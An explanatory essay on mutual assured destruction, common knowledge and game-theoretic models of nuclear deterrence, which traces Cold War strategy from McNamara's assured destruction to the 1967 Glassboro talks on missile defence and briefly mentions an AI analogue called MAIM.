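# Common knowledge and deterrence: mutual assured destruction and the analogy to AI

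## What are mutual assured destruction and common knowledge?

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each of two nuclear powers could destroy the other even after absorbing a surprise attack. The United States and the Soviet Union were in that condition for much of the Cold War, and many strategists credit it with keeping them from nuclear war. The usual explanation is that each government expected ruin if it attacked and knew that the other expected the same. Philosophers and economists study this kind of knowledge about other people's knowledge under the name of common knowledge. Some writers on AI have since borrowed the idea of MAD. In a proposed regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rival states would threaten sabotage to deter one another from racing to superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks).

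### Deterrence as a belief

Deterrence means discouraging people from an act by changing what they expect to follow from it. *The Eroding Balance of Terror* (Foreign Affairs, 2018) distinguishes deterrence by denial, which persuades opponents that an attack would probably fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades them that even a successful attack would bring them more harm than gain. Interceptors around a city are a means of denial, while a submarine that can destroy the attacker's cities after its own side's are gone is a means of punishment. MAD relies on punishment, and so it broke with older military thinking. The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1946 that armed forces had existed to win wars, but that from then on their chief purpose must be to avert them. The New York Review of Books reprinted the passage as the classic statement of this change.

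Deterrence depends on what the opponent thinks. *An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"* (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, 1972) called it "a psychological phenomenon", because an attack that looks like madness to one leader may look sensible to another. The paper contrasts the views of two American officials. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, held that any real political leader would regard even one hydrogen bomb on one city as a catastrophic blunder. Harold Brown, a former Secretary of the Air Force, replied in effect that what counts as unacceptable damage depends on what there is to gain, and that Soviet leaders might accept heavy losses if they expected to dominate Europe afterwards. Counting warheads could not settle this disagreement, because it was about how other leaders think. The paper also noted that around 1960 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev benefited greatly politically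 because others believed in a Soviet missile lead that did not exist.

A deterrent threat depends on capability, will and credibility, and it can fail for lack of any one of them. According to a 1976 study text for American air force officers, reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001), deterrence requires forces strong enough to threaten what the enemy values, the will to use them, and an enemy convinced of both. Capability and will are facts about the party making the threat, while credibility is the degree to which the threatened party believes that the other can and will act. Robert McNamara, the American Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, argued in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967) that the ability to retaliate had to be real, and that a potential aggressor had to believe in that ability and in the will to use it.

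The threatened party must also know which act would trigger the response. This act is called the threshold, or red line. Under its 1950s policy of "massive retaliation", the United States threatened to use its full atomic arsenal in response to Soviet aggression, without specifying which acts would qualify. A review that President Kennedy initiated in 1961 judged the policy neither credible nor morally satisfying. McNamara later defined the threshold as a nuclear attack on the United States or its allies. In practice it was less clear, because Washington also kept open the option of using nuclear weapons first if it was losing a conventional war in Europe.

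Somebody has to convey all this to the other side. General Thomas Power, who had led the American strategic bomber force, made communication one of his two basic principles of deterrence, in a passage that Boylan, Brennan and Kahn (1972), in *Alternatives to Assured Destruction*, quoted at length: the Soviets must "know at all times" what American forces could do. (Power wanted them to know that America would win, a different message from the one MAD implies.)

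Assurance is the part of deterrence that people most easily forget. A threat to punish an attack implies a promise not to harm a party that holds back, and without that promise the party gains nothing by restraint. McNamara applied the same reasoning to the conduct of a war in a 1962 speech at Ann Arbor. He argued that Moscow would have no reason to spare American cities if American forces could only strike everything at once, including Soviet cities, but would have a strong reason to spare them if the United States held back enough weapons to destroy Soviet society later.

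### Forces that survive a first strike

Weapons that an enemy can destroy on the ground are of little use for retaliation. "The Delicate Balance of Terror", an essay by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, discusses this problem. Introducing a reprint of the essay, the editor John Loosbrock advised readers to base deterrence on "what we would have left". Strategists therefore distinguish first-strike from second-strike capability. A state has a first-strike capability if it can eliminate the other side's retaliatory forces by attacking first, which requires far more than the ability to fire first. It has a second-strike capability if enough of its own forces would survive such an attack to retaliate with devastating effect.

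MAD requires that both sides have a second-strike capability and neither has a first-strike capability. Henry Rowen, introducing Sokolski's *Getting MAD* (2004), wrote that if both sides' forces are vulnerable, whoever shoots first gains a large advantage. In a crisis, each side then has a reason to pre-empt, that is, to strike because an enemy attack seems imminent.

From the mid-1950s American planners protected their forces in three main ways. They put missiles in hardened underground silos, spread far enough apart that one warhead could not destroy several. They kept bombers on alert and made plans to disperse them among many airfields. They sent missiles to sea in submarines, which the Soviet Navy could not find. By 1967 McNamara could list 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers below ground, 41 Polaris submarines with 656 launchers, and about 600 long-range bombers, some 40 per cent of them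 on high alert.

In his *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson on the budget for fiscal year 1968, McNamara had also compared the ten-year cost of delivering a thousand pounds of payload by different missiles. Minuteman, which was based in silos, would cost $6.2 million if nobody attacked, $6.9 million after a light Soviet attack and $62 million after a heavy one. Polaris, which was carried by submarines, would cost $31.8 million in all three cases. These figures imply that a heavy attack would leave only about a tenth of the Minuteman payload usable but would destroy none of the Polaris payload. Polaris therefore cost about five times as much as Minuteman if there was no attack, but only about half as much after a heavy attack, which was the case that mattered most.

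According to Boylan and colleagues, the standard reason for not relying on submarines alone was that an enemy could concentrate all its resources on defeating a single type of force, but would have to solve three separate problems at once if it faced three types.

### Where the phrase came from

McNamara's own term was "assured destruction", by which he meant the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor, at any time, even after a surprise first strike. The term also gave him a way to limit requests for weapons. After the Ann Arbor speech, in which he had proposed aiming at Soviet forces and sparing cities, air force leaders asked for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles. To determine how much was enough, his staff decided that the surviving weapons should be able to destroy half of Soviet industry and 20 to 25 per cent of the population. They put the requirement at the equivalent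 of 400 megatons for each of the three kinds of force. History News Network describes the reasoning as a thought experiment in which one-megaton bombs are dropped on the Soviet Union one after another, beginning with Moscow. By about the 400th, each further bomb adds little damage.

So the number came from a curve of diminishing returns, not from evidence about what Soviet leaders feared. William Kaufmann, one of McNamara's aides, later called assured destruction "a white lie" and said that its main use was to fend off the air force. Assured destruction was not a war plan either. Russell Dougherty, a former head of Strategic Air Command, maintained that his planners never targeted cities as such, although strikes on military targets would have killed tens of millions of civilians.

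Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, a co-author of the two 1972 papers and an opponent of assured destruction, added the word "mutual" to obtain the acronym MAD. He pointed out in a 1969 *New York Times* article that the destruction would run both ways. He accepted that technology and politics might make the situation unavoidable for a time, but he objected to creating it on purpose, so that a failure of the system would exterminate millions of civilians by design. He thought governments should look for ways out.

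### A condition and a doctrine

Brennan's complaint already contains a distinction that much writing on MAD blurs, and that strategists now associate mainly with the political scientist Robert Jervis. MAD can mean a physical condition, in which neither of two countries can prevent the other from destroying it, or a doctrine, under which governments accept that condition as desirable and arrange their forces to preserve it. In *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter*, Jervis argued from the condition. Once both sides have second-strike forces, he argued, their populations are exposed, superiority no longer ensures victory, and only a first-strike capability could restore the earlier situation.

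Rowen distinguished MAD as a doctrine from MAD as a condition. The doctrine tells a government to target the other side's people rather than its weapons, and not to defend against its missiles. A government might forgo defences because it thinks they are destabilising, or because it has found that they don't work. Only the first reason reflects belief in the doctrine. A government with the second reason is simply in the condition, and would build defences if they became feasible. Rowen concluded that Moscow never came to see its own vulnerability as a good thing. Washington did not follow the doctrine consistently either. From the Nixon administration onwards, successive Secretaries of Defense shifted targeting plans from cities towards military forces, but the country remained as vulnerable as before.

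The condition depends partly on policy. In 1968 McNamara estimated that certain wars of the mid-1970s might kill 120 million Americans, and that defences costing $10 billion to $20 billion could cut this to between 10 and 40 million. His side expected the Soviet Union to cancel the gain by adding missiles, but Brennan's side doubted that it would. If Brennan was right, vulnerability was partly a choice. Sources also disagree about when the condition began. A later Foreign Affairs article held that by the early 1960s neither superpower could wipe out the other's retaliatory force, whereas Boylan and colleagues thought an American first strike was still feasible at about that time.

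Popular definitions often add knowledge as a condition. CNAS's *We Need Mutually Assured Destruction* (2017), a commentary from a Washington think tank, says that MAD exists when each side "knows" that the other could destroy it. That wording assumes an answer to the question at issue, because two countries could each be able to destroy the other without one of them realising it.

### Private, mutual and common knowledge

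A fact is private knowledge when only one party knows it. It is mutual knowledge when every party knows it, though each may think that nobody else does. It is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969), and the game theorist Robert Aumann independently gave a mathematical one in 1976.

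Whether a fact is common knowledge, or merely known to everyone, can change what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates this with a picnic. Cathy and Mark both have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not their own. The cook announces that at least one diner is messy, and says he will keep ringing a bell until everyone messy has wiped their face. Both already knew that at least one diner was messy, since each could see the other. At the first ring, neither moves. Cathy then reasons that if her own face were clean, Mark would have seen no sauce and known that he was the messy one. Since he did not move, her face must be messy. Mark reasons the same way, and both wipe their faces at the second ring. Without the announcement, neither would have done so, however many times the cook rang the bell.

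Before he spoke, both diners knew that somebody was messy, but Cathy did not know that Mark knew. As far as she could tell, her own face might be clean, in which case Mark would see no messy face. With three messy diners, everyone knows that everyone knows, but the third level of knowledge is missing, and with four, the fourth is missing. Even a gap several levels up is enough to keep everyone from acting.

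*E*(*A*) means "everyone knows *A*" and is the first level of mutual knowledge. *E*(*E*(*A*)) is the second level, and *A* is common knowledge if every statement in this endless series is true. Beliefs about other people's beliefs are called higher-order beliefs. Aumann's version starts from the situations that each person cannot tell apart. Cathy cannot rule out that only Mark is messy, and in that case Mark could not rule out that nobody is. This chain of doubts leads to a situation in which "someone is messy" is false, so that fact is not common knowledge. The cook's announcement rules out that situation and makes the fact common knowledge.

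No one can think through infinitely many levels, so Lewis started from a public event, such as an announcement that everyone hears and can see the others hearing. The event gives each person reason to believe the fact and reason to believe that the others have the same reason, so anyone who wants to can work out the higher levels. Two features of his account matter for nuclear rivals. First, it assumes that the parties know they share standards of reasoning and background information, which is a demanding assumption for enemies. Second, it concerns belief, and Lewis later regretted the word "knowledge" because what people hold in common may be false.

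A claim that deterrence needs common knowledge therefore has to specify which facts must be known, who must know them, and how many levels of "I know that you know" are required. The relevant fact might be that the forces would survive, that leaders would use them, where the threshold lies, or that restraint would bring safety. Those who must know it might be only the heads of government, or also the officers who would read the radar screens and carry out the orders. It may be enough that Moscow believes Washington can retaliate. Perhaps Washington must also believe that Moscow believes this, since otherwise it might fear an attack and strike first. Or perhaps Moscow must in turn be confident that Washington has that belief.

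## What must each side believe for deterrence to hold?

Deterrence can require more or fewer levels of belief, depending on what each side fears. In the simplest case, one government is considering attacking another, and only one belief matters.

### One attacker and one threat

Suppose that an attack brings a gain of *G* if the defender does not answer it, and a loss of *L* if the defender retaliates. Doing nothing brings zero. An attacker who puts the chance of retaliation at *p* expects (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* from attacking. This sum is negative, and the threat deters, whenever

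*p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If *G* is 10 and *L* is 1,000, the right-hand side is 10/1,010, or about 1 per cent. If *L* is 20, it is 10/30, or about 33 per cent. A threat of ruin can therefore deter an attacker who thinks the defender will almost certainly not carry it out, but a threat of moderate harm deters only if the attacker thinks retaliation is fairly likely.

The only belief in this calculation is the attacker's estimate of *p*. The defender need not know the estimate, or even that anyone is considering an attack. The estimate need not be accurate either, so a successful bluff deters as well as a real arsenal does, and an arsenal the attacker doesn't know about has no deterrent effect.

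McGeorge Bundy thought that even one bomb on one city would be a catastrophic blunder. He gave the name "existential deterrence" to the idea that the mere existence of large nuclear arsenals makes leaders cautious, whatever governments announce about doctrine or targets, because no attacker can rule out a nuclear reply. The political scientist Frank Zagare, in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, counts Bundy among those who believe that possessing nuclear weapons all but guarantees peace. *Deterrence theory* (2010), a survey of the field, quotes a similar view that a country in a conventional world can sensibly attack if it thinks success is probable, but a country facing nuclear weapons will hold back if it sees "only a possibility that its adversary will retaliate".

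The same survey cites evidence that non-nuclear states in conflict with nuclear powers have shown no particular caution. This is evidence against any general claim that nuclear weapons keep the peace, but it is weaker evidence against the inequality, because a non-nuclear state may reasonably think the chance of nuclear retaliation for a limited attack is below 1 per cent.

The result also depends on what the attacker expects if it does nothing. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), which Daniel Ellsberg wrote as an economist at the RAND Corporation, lists events that could make peace look worse to Moscow, among them defeat in a limited war, the loss of allies and uprisings at home. If peace were worth −50 to the attacker in the first example, deterrence would require a *p* of about 6 per cent instead of 1. That is still low, but the defender has done nothing to cause the increase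 and may not notice it.

### Fear of a first strike

A government with nothing to gain from war may still pre-empt if it fears an attack.

Suppose that two governments each choose between waiting and striking, and count only their costs. If both wait, neither pays anything. A government that waits while its rival strikes pays *L*. A government that strikes a waiting rival pays *a*, mostly through the rival's retaliation. If both strike, each pays *M*. A government that puts the chance of a rival strike at *q* therefore expects to pay *qL* if it waits and (1 − *q*)*a* + *qM* if it strikes. Waiting is at least as good as long as

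*q* ≤ *a*/(*a* + *L* − *M*).

The costs below are invented, but they show how much the type of force matters.

| | Vulnerable forces | Survivable forces |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of waiting while the rival strikes (*L*) | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of striking a waiting rival (*a*) | 10 | 90 |
| Cost if both strike (*M*) | 60 | 95 |
| Highest *q* at which waiting is best | 0.20 | 0.95 |

A first strike on vulnerable forces destroys most of the weapons that would have been used to retaliate, so the attacker suffers little and prevents a lot of damage. If the forces can survive the strike, the attacker suffers almost as much as the victim.

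In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling expressed the same condition by comparing two mistakes. A government should wait while the odds of a rival strike are lower than the loss from attacking by mistake divided by the loss from waiting by mistake. The loss from attacking by mistake is *a*, because the rival would have waited. The loss from waiting by mistake is *L* − *M*, the extra damage from letting the rival shoot unopposed. In the vulnerable case the ratio is 10 to 40, so waiting stops being best once the odds of an attack pass one to four. In the survivable case the ratio is 90 to 5, so waiting remains best until the odds pass 18 to one.

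Ellsberg called the highest tolerable value of *q* the "critical risk". In his version, the attacker loses the same amount from a first strike whether or not the rival was about to attack, so *M* equals *a* and the formula simplifies to *a*/*L*. He pointed out that deterrence can fail even when a first strike would leave the attacker much worse off than peace, if being struck first would be far worse still and the attacker thinks a strike by the other side is likely enough. If its critical risk were low, Moscow might rationally strike on the kind of ambiguous signs of attack that any warning system produces from time to time.

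His main remedy was to protect American weapons without making them much better at striking first, for example by moving them to submarines or hardened sites. A Soviet first strike would then achieve so little that Moscow might prefer to wait even if it felt sure an American attack was coming.

Other additions to the arsenal could have the opposite effect. Ellsberg considered a plan to put intermediate-range missiles in Europe at fixed, exposed sites from which they would be slow to launch. A surprise Soviet attack would destroy most of them, so they would hardly add to Moscow's losses if it struck first. But they would do great damage if America struck first, which would increase what Moscow stood to lose by waiting too long. In his simplified formula, if *a* stays at 10 while *L* rises from 100 to 200, the critical risk falls from 10 per cent to 5. Moscow would also have reason to think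 an American attack more likely, because the missiles would make one more rewarding. The plan could therefore weaken deterrence even though it added firepower.

The type of force also changes what the rivals must know about each other. A government with a critical risk of 20 per cent has to be at least 80 per cent confident that its rival will wait, so it has to study the rival's intentions, including what the rival thinks the government itself intends. A government with a critical risk of 95 per cent can wait even if it thinks an attack is probable. It still has to know that the rival's forces would survive, but missiles in silos and submarines at sea are easier to assess than a foreign leader's state of mind.

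### Can fear feed on itself?

A government with vulnerable forces has to estimate *q*, and *q* depends partly on what the rival expects that government to do. Schelling had taken up this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND paper that became a chapter of his book. His example is an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same. Schelling asked whether a small initial danger could grow in this way between two rational people.

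He first tried writing the fears as a series. *P*₁ is the chance that the rival simply wants to attack, *P*₂ the chance that he thinks I want to, *P*₃ the chance that he thinks I think he wants to, and so on. The overall chance of attack is then

1 − (1 − *P*₁)(1 − *P*₂)(1 − *P*₃)…

If every term were 5 per cent, ten of them would combine to give a danger of about 40 per cent. Schelling rejected this approach because no rule generates the series. Each term is a separate guess, and people can include only as many as they have the time and stamina to think about.

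He then built a model in which each side has some basic chance of attacking when it should not, through madness, error or a desire for war that the other side has overlooked. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and suffering a surprise attack −0.5. If the basic chance is 20 per cent on each side, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking a rival who means to wait is worth 0.4, so both wait. At 80 per cent on each side, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. When both sides have the same basic chance, each side's chance of attacking stays at that level if it is below 50 per cent, but war is certain if it is above 50 per cent. One dangerous side is enough to cause war. If one side's basic chance is 80 per cent and the other's is 20, the safer side attacks in self-defence, and the more dangerous side, foreseeing this, attacks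 as well.

Fears about fears therefore have no effect in this model, and Schelling called them "superfluous". Each side can see that the basic danger is too small to make the other strike in self-defence, so it has nothing more to fear. But this result depends on his assumption that both basic chances were "fully known and known to be known". That assumption makes the size of the danger common knowledge, whereas real governments have to guess at it.

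The spiral returned when he dropped the simple choice between attacking and waiting. Two nervous people with guns may each become a little more likely to shoot as the other grows more frightened, without either deciding to. Warning systems can produce the same pattern between calm governments. A system may miss a real bomber or mistake a seagull for one, and on a fixed budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. If Washington thinks a Soviet attack has become more likely, it will sensibly demand less evidence before it launches. That makes an accidental American attack more likely, so it is sensible for Moscow to demand less evidence too.

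Both sides would be safer with less sensitive systems, but Schelling saw that they would struggle to enforce an agreement, because an inspector can count radar stations but would find it much harder to observe how long a commander will wait to be sure. He looked for measures the rival could see, such as forces that plainly could not carry out a surprise attack. The richer side might even pay to improve its rival's warning system. He compared the two governments to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they cannot do business.

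### The electronic mail game

Schelling assumed that neither side had higher-order doubts. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein (1989) asked what happens when two parties come very close to common knowledge but do not reach it. The economist Strzalecki describes the game using two generals who face a common enemy.

In one version, the enemy is either weak or, more likely, strong. An attack succeeds only if the enemy is weak and both generals attack. A general who attacks alone loses more than each would gain from a joint victory. Only the first general learns whether the enemy is weak. If it is, her computer automatically sends a message to the second general's computer, which sends back a confirmation. The first computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Each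 general sees only how many messages his or her own computer has sent. The two computers send about a hundred messages in total on average.

It seems that a few confirmations should be enough, but the following reasoning rules out an attack after any number of them:

- If the first general learns that the enemy is strong, she does not attack.
- If the second general has received nothing, either the enemy is strong or the enemy is weak and the first message got lost. The enemy is much more likely to be strong, so he does not attack.
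- If the first general has sent one message and received no confirmation, either her message got lost, which had a 1 per cent chance, or it arrived and the reply got lost, which had a 0.99 per cent chance. It is therefore slightly more likely than not, at 50.25 per cent, that the second general has heard nothing and will stay put. Attacking alone would cost more than victory would bring, so she does not attack.
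- If the second general has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more, he makes the same calculation. His confirmation probably got lost, which would put the first general in the position just described, so he does not attack.

The same argument applies to every further message. After fifty messages, both generals know that the enemy is weak, know that the other knows it, and so on through dozens of levels, yet neither attacks. If the enemy's weakness were common knowledge, they could attack together and win.

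For nuclear rivals, standing down is the risky act. Two governments might both prefer peace, exchange assurances and confirm each one, and still each doubt that the other will stand down, just as each general in the two generals problem doubts that the other will attack.

This result does not depend on automatic replies. *Faulty Communication*, a paper on variants of the game, extends it to messages with more realistic timing and to groups of more than two who meet publicly but never all at once. A better objection is that people do not follow the induction to its end, which Strzalecki notes is widely recognised among economists. He doubts that people have the cognitive ability to do so even in fairly simple games. Two human generals with fifty confirmations would probably attack. But it is uncomfortable for nuclear deterrence to depend on leaders not thinking the problem through, because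 governments employ people to do exactly that.

### Approximate common belief

The game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet gave a more reassuring answer in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (1989). They replaced certainty with a level of confidence, *p*, which is separate from the chance of retaliation. A fact is a common *p*-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least *p*, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that everyone does so, and so on without end. If *p* is close enough to 1, people can behave almost as they would under common knowledge. How close it has to be depends on what they stand to lose.

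The generals have many levels of knowledge but too little confidence, because a general waiting for a confirmation always thinks his last message was slightly more likely than not to have been lost. However many messages get through, the enemy's weakness is a common belief only at a level just under 50 per cent.

The generals would do better with a single message and no confirmations. The first general would be 99 per cent sure it had arrived, and the second, on receiving it, would know that the first was this sure. The enemy's weakness would then be a common belief at 99 per cent, and they could attack together unless defeat was about 99 times as bad as victory was good. Confirmations do harm in this example because each general comes to expect them and is alarmed when one fails to arrive.

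The same test applies to the two types of nuclear force. With the vulnerable forces in the table, a government needs at least 80 per cent confidence that its rival will wait. With the survivable forces, it needs only about 5 per cent. A common belief at just under 50 per cent is therefore strong enough only when forces are survivable. Secure retaliation makes the doubts in Rubinstein's game much less dangerous, but it does not make peace certain, because two governments that were each sure the other would attack would still both strike.

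### Doubts about motives

Rubinstein's generals share a goal and doubt only whether a message arrived, but governments also doubt one another's motives. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, modelled two governments that decide at the same moment whether to acquire new weapons. Nearly all governments in the model would prefer that neither side arm, but would rather arm than be the only one without new weapons. They differ in how much suspicion would make them arm, and each knows only its own threshold. A very small share are aggressive and arm whatever they expect the other side to do.

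Suppose that 1 per cent of governments are aggressive, and another 2 per cent are so cautious that they arm if there is a 1 per cent chance of facing an armed rival. The chance of facing an armed rival is then 3 per cent, which makes more governments arm, and so on. Every government ends up arming if, at each step, the share that would arm is larger than the chance of facing an armed rival. Baliga and Sjöström showed that in such cases the game has only one equilibrium, meaning a pattern of choices from which no party would gain by departing alone. In that equilibrium both governments arm for certain, although each thinks the other is extremely unlikely to be aggressive.

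Jervis had attributed such arms-race spirals to irrationality, reasoning that leaders who understood the spiral could avoid it, but the governments in this model understand it perfectly and arm anyway. The result requires governments to vary enough in how they weigh the costs that, at every level of fear, some government is just afraid enough to arm. An earlier model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd had only two types of state, greedy and security-seeking, and a few greedy states did not cause the rest to arm.

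In Baliga and Sjöström's model, talk can stop the spread even if nobody can enforce a promise. Messages can carry information even though every government wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has a reason to sound peaceful. The model has three kinds of government. A very tough one will arm in any case and a normal one will almost certainly not, and both send a friendly message to make the rival less likely to arm. A fairly tough one mainly wants to do whatever its rival does, so it sends a hostile message, which makes the rival more likely to arm but removes the uncertainty about what the rival will do. If aggressive governments are rare enough, these messages reduce the chance of an arms race almost to zero. Baliga and Sjöström noted that such talk cannot help if the cause is Schelling's faulty warning system. It also fails if striking first is so advantageous that each side would attack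 a rival it expected to wait.

In what economists call global games, each party observes the same situation with a small error. A government that sees signs that waiting is safe has to allow for a rival that sees slightly worse signs, and that rival has to allow for the other side seeing worse signs still. If the situation were common knowledge, "both wait" and "both strike" might each be an equilibrium. Small errors can leave only one of them, often the one that is less risky to choose when unsure what the other side will do, even if both parties would prefer the other outcome.

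Chassang and Padró i Miquel used this approach to study deterrence in *Conflict and deterrence under strategic risk* (2010). They distinguished the pre-emptive motive for war from a predatory one, attacking a peaceful rival for gain. In their model, more weapons always help to keep the peace when both sides have complete information. Under strategic risk, when each side is unsure what the other will do, adding weapons can help at some levels of armament and do harm at others.

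The second inequality gives a rough idea of why, though it is much simpler than their model. With the vulnerable forces in the table, the critical risk is 20 per cent. If both sides add powerful but exposed weapons, striking a waiting rival might cost 20 instead of 10, mutual strikes 100 and waiting too long 250. The punishment for an unprovoked attack has then doubled, which weakens the predatory motive, but the critical risk has fallen to 12 per cent because the penalty for going second has grown faster. If both sides then protect these weapons, so that striking a waiting rival costs 230 and mutual strikes cost 240, the critical risk rises to 96 per cent.

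Chassang and Padró i Miquel also found that under strategic risk, an imbalance in military strength can make peace easier to keep. One plausible reason is that a much stronger side has little to fear from a first strike, so its weaker neighbour has less reason to worry that it will attack out of fear. Their related work on defensive weapons starts with the case of complete information, where peace lasts only if continued peace is worth more than a surprise attack. A government that builds defences reduces the retaliation it would suffer, which weakens its own reason for restraint.

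Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, found that fear of a rival's aggression makes a government more aggressive when war would do little damage and the advantage of moving first is large. Otherwise the government becomes more cautious, because it wants to avoid a clash. Nuclear war would do enormous damage, so the remaining danger is a large advantage in moving first, which second-strike forces are meant to remove.

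### Why retaliate once deterrence has failed?

The argument for secure forces assumes that a government would use them. S. M. Amadae argues in *Deterrence* (2015) that mutual assured destruction depends on a threat to destroy the other country after deterrence has failed, when doing so would only kill innocent civilians. Better information does not help, because an attacker who knew the defender's mind perfectly would know that the defender had no reason to carry out the threat.

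In the simplest model, a challenger decides whether to attack, and the defender then decides whether to concede or fight. Because both regard war as the worst outcome, the defender does better by conceding if attacked. The challenger foresees this and attacks. Zagare and the mathematician Marc Kilgour call this problem the "paradox of mutual deterrence".

Strategists have proposed two main ways to make the defender's threat credible. The defender can irrevocably commit to fight, for example by destroying its own means of retreat, or it can threaten to raise the risk of a war that neither side fully controls. The first works only if the commitment is irrevocable, because a defender who can still change its mind after the attack has the same reason to concede as before. Zagare objects that the standard theory requires leaders to be rational when others deter them and irrational when they deter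 others.

According to Amadae, doubts of this kind influenced American policy in the 1970s. Planners thought massive retaliation was hard to believe because it would be immoral and pointless, and they looked for limited strikes that might serve some purpose in a war. President Carter's moral scruples were so well known that nobody could believe he would order the destruction of Soviet cities. In 1980 he signed a directive that prepared the country to fight a prolonged nuclear war.

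Zagare and Kilgour (2000), in *Perfect Deterrence*, tried to solve the problem by dropping the assumption that war is always the worst outcome. Some governments would rather fight than concede, and only their threats are credible, because only they would have a reason to carry them out. The theory is named after the "perfect" equilibria of game theory, in which every choice must be rational when a player would have to make it, even if play never reaches that point. A threat must also be "capable", meaning that carrying it out would leave the challenger worse off than if it had held back.

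If the challenger does not know which kind of defender it faces, *p* in the first inequality is the chance that the defender is the kind that would fight. In the example with *L* at 1,000, a 1 per cent chance would be enough to deter the challenger. A supporter of existential deterrence can argue that no attacker could be 99 per cent sure that a country it had just devastated would not retaliate. Leaders might want revenge, or officers might carry out orders that nobody was left to cancel.

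Zagare and Kilgour's approach suggests the counterargument that *p* and *L* are not independent. A threat that would also ruin the defender becomes less believable as the ruin gets worse, so raising *L* can lower the *p* that the attacker assigns. Zagare therefore favours a minimum deterrent, destructive enough to hurt an attacker but not so destructive that nobody believes the threat. The disagreement is mostly about the size of a small probability. Bundy's view holds only if that probability stays above about 1 per cent when a government is deciding whether to complete its own destruction. That seems likely after an attack on the country's cities, but it is much less clear after a limited attack or one on an ally.

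In support of the theory, Zagare cites a study of 2,536 settlements of disputes between states from 1816 to 1992, in which settlements imposed by one side lasted longer than negotiated ones. The theory predicts this because after an imposed settlement, usually only one side wants change and needs deterring. Zagare is assessing his own theory, however. Most of the disputes also predate nuclear weapons or were between countries that had none, so the study is better evidence for the point about satisfied and dissatisfied states than for any claim about nuclear threats.

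The theory also shows that higher-order beliefs can matter with only one challenger and one defender. Zagare adds a third move, in which a challenger that meets resistance either backs down or fights. Suppose both sides regard war as the worst outcome. The challenger would then back down if the defender resisted. The defender expects this and would resist, so the challenger makes no demand. Deterrence succeeds although neither side would choose war. Now suppose the challenger would rather fight than back down, and the defender knows it. The defender would concede, so the challenger makes its demand and deterrence fails.

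In the peaceful version, the challenger holds back because it believes the defender expects it to back down. A challenger that feared war just as much would make the demand if it thought the defender saw it as a government that would rather fight than be humiliated.

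## Did Washington and Moscow understand mutual destruction in the same way?

How close either superpower came to striking first depended on what its leaders believed about the other. Historians can now check some of those beliefs against documents and interviews. The best evidence that the two governments thought alike is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which both gave up trying to defend their whole territory against missiles. The documents support only part of the familiar account of the treaty, in which American officials taught Soviet leaders that such defences were dangerous and Moscow accepted this after five years.

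### From Glassboro to the ABM Treaty

Soviet engineers first intercepted a ballistic missile in 1961, and the Soviet Union then began building a defensive system around Moscow. McNamara argued against such systems on the grounds that a rival could cancel them out, since adding warheads costs less than adding the interceptors to stop them. He argued that the rival would do so because it could not accept losing its ability to retaliate, and that both sides would end up with more weapons without being any safer.

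McNamara made this case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch on 23 June 1967, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2020), the United States first put the proposition to Soviet leaders at this summit. The National Security Archive (2021), which publishes declassified documents, describes Kosygin as "bemused".

But Kosygin had heard the argument before, from the British foreign secretary, George Brown, in London in February. According to the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), an American official's notes from the British record, Kosygin said he "fully understood" that one side's defences stimulate the other to build new offensive weapons, but he objected to the conclusion. He said any child knew that offensive weapons were cheaper, and he asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing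 people in the cheapest possible way". He argued that if every country could perfect its defences, nuclear war would lose its force. He also predicted that any money saved on interceptors would go into missiles.

That last objection made sense if the Americans wanted to limit only defences. At Glassboro, McNamara proposed limiting both offensive and defensive weapons. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, a summary that Read probably compiled early in 1968, reports that Kosygin said he would agree if the Americans considered the two together. President Johnson pointed out in the afternoon that McNamara had just suggested this. Kosygin answered that he was still shocked by an earlier speech in which McNamara had compared the costs. Two days later he added that talks on cutting military budgets could only be academic while the war in Vietnam went on.

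Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought that McNamara had been more convincing in private and that the large audience at lunch had inhibited him. An American diplomat in Moscow passed this on that August in a letter now held by the National Security Archive (1967). The lunch also ended before McNamara had finished. In Lewis's theory, an announcement in front of everyone is the ideal way to create common knowledge, but at Glassboro the audience seems to have made McNamara less persuasive.

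McNamara then made his own position harder to interpret. On 2 August, Rostow (1967) reported in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* that McNamara had drafted a speech announcing a thin American missile defence against China, which would also give Minuteman missiles considerable protection against a Soviet attack. This became the *Mutual Deterrence* speech of September. Defending silos is compatible with McNamara's theory, because it protects the means of retaliation and leaves cities exposed. But only a Soviet official who already accepted the theory could see why this defence was harmless and the one around Moscow was not.

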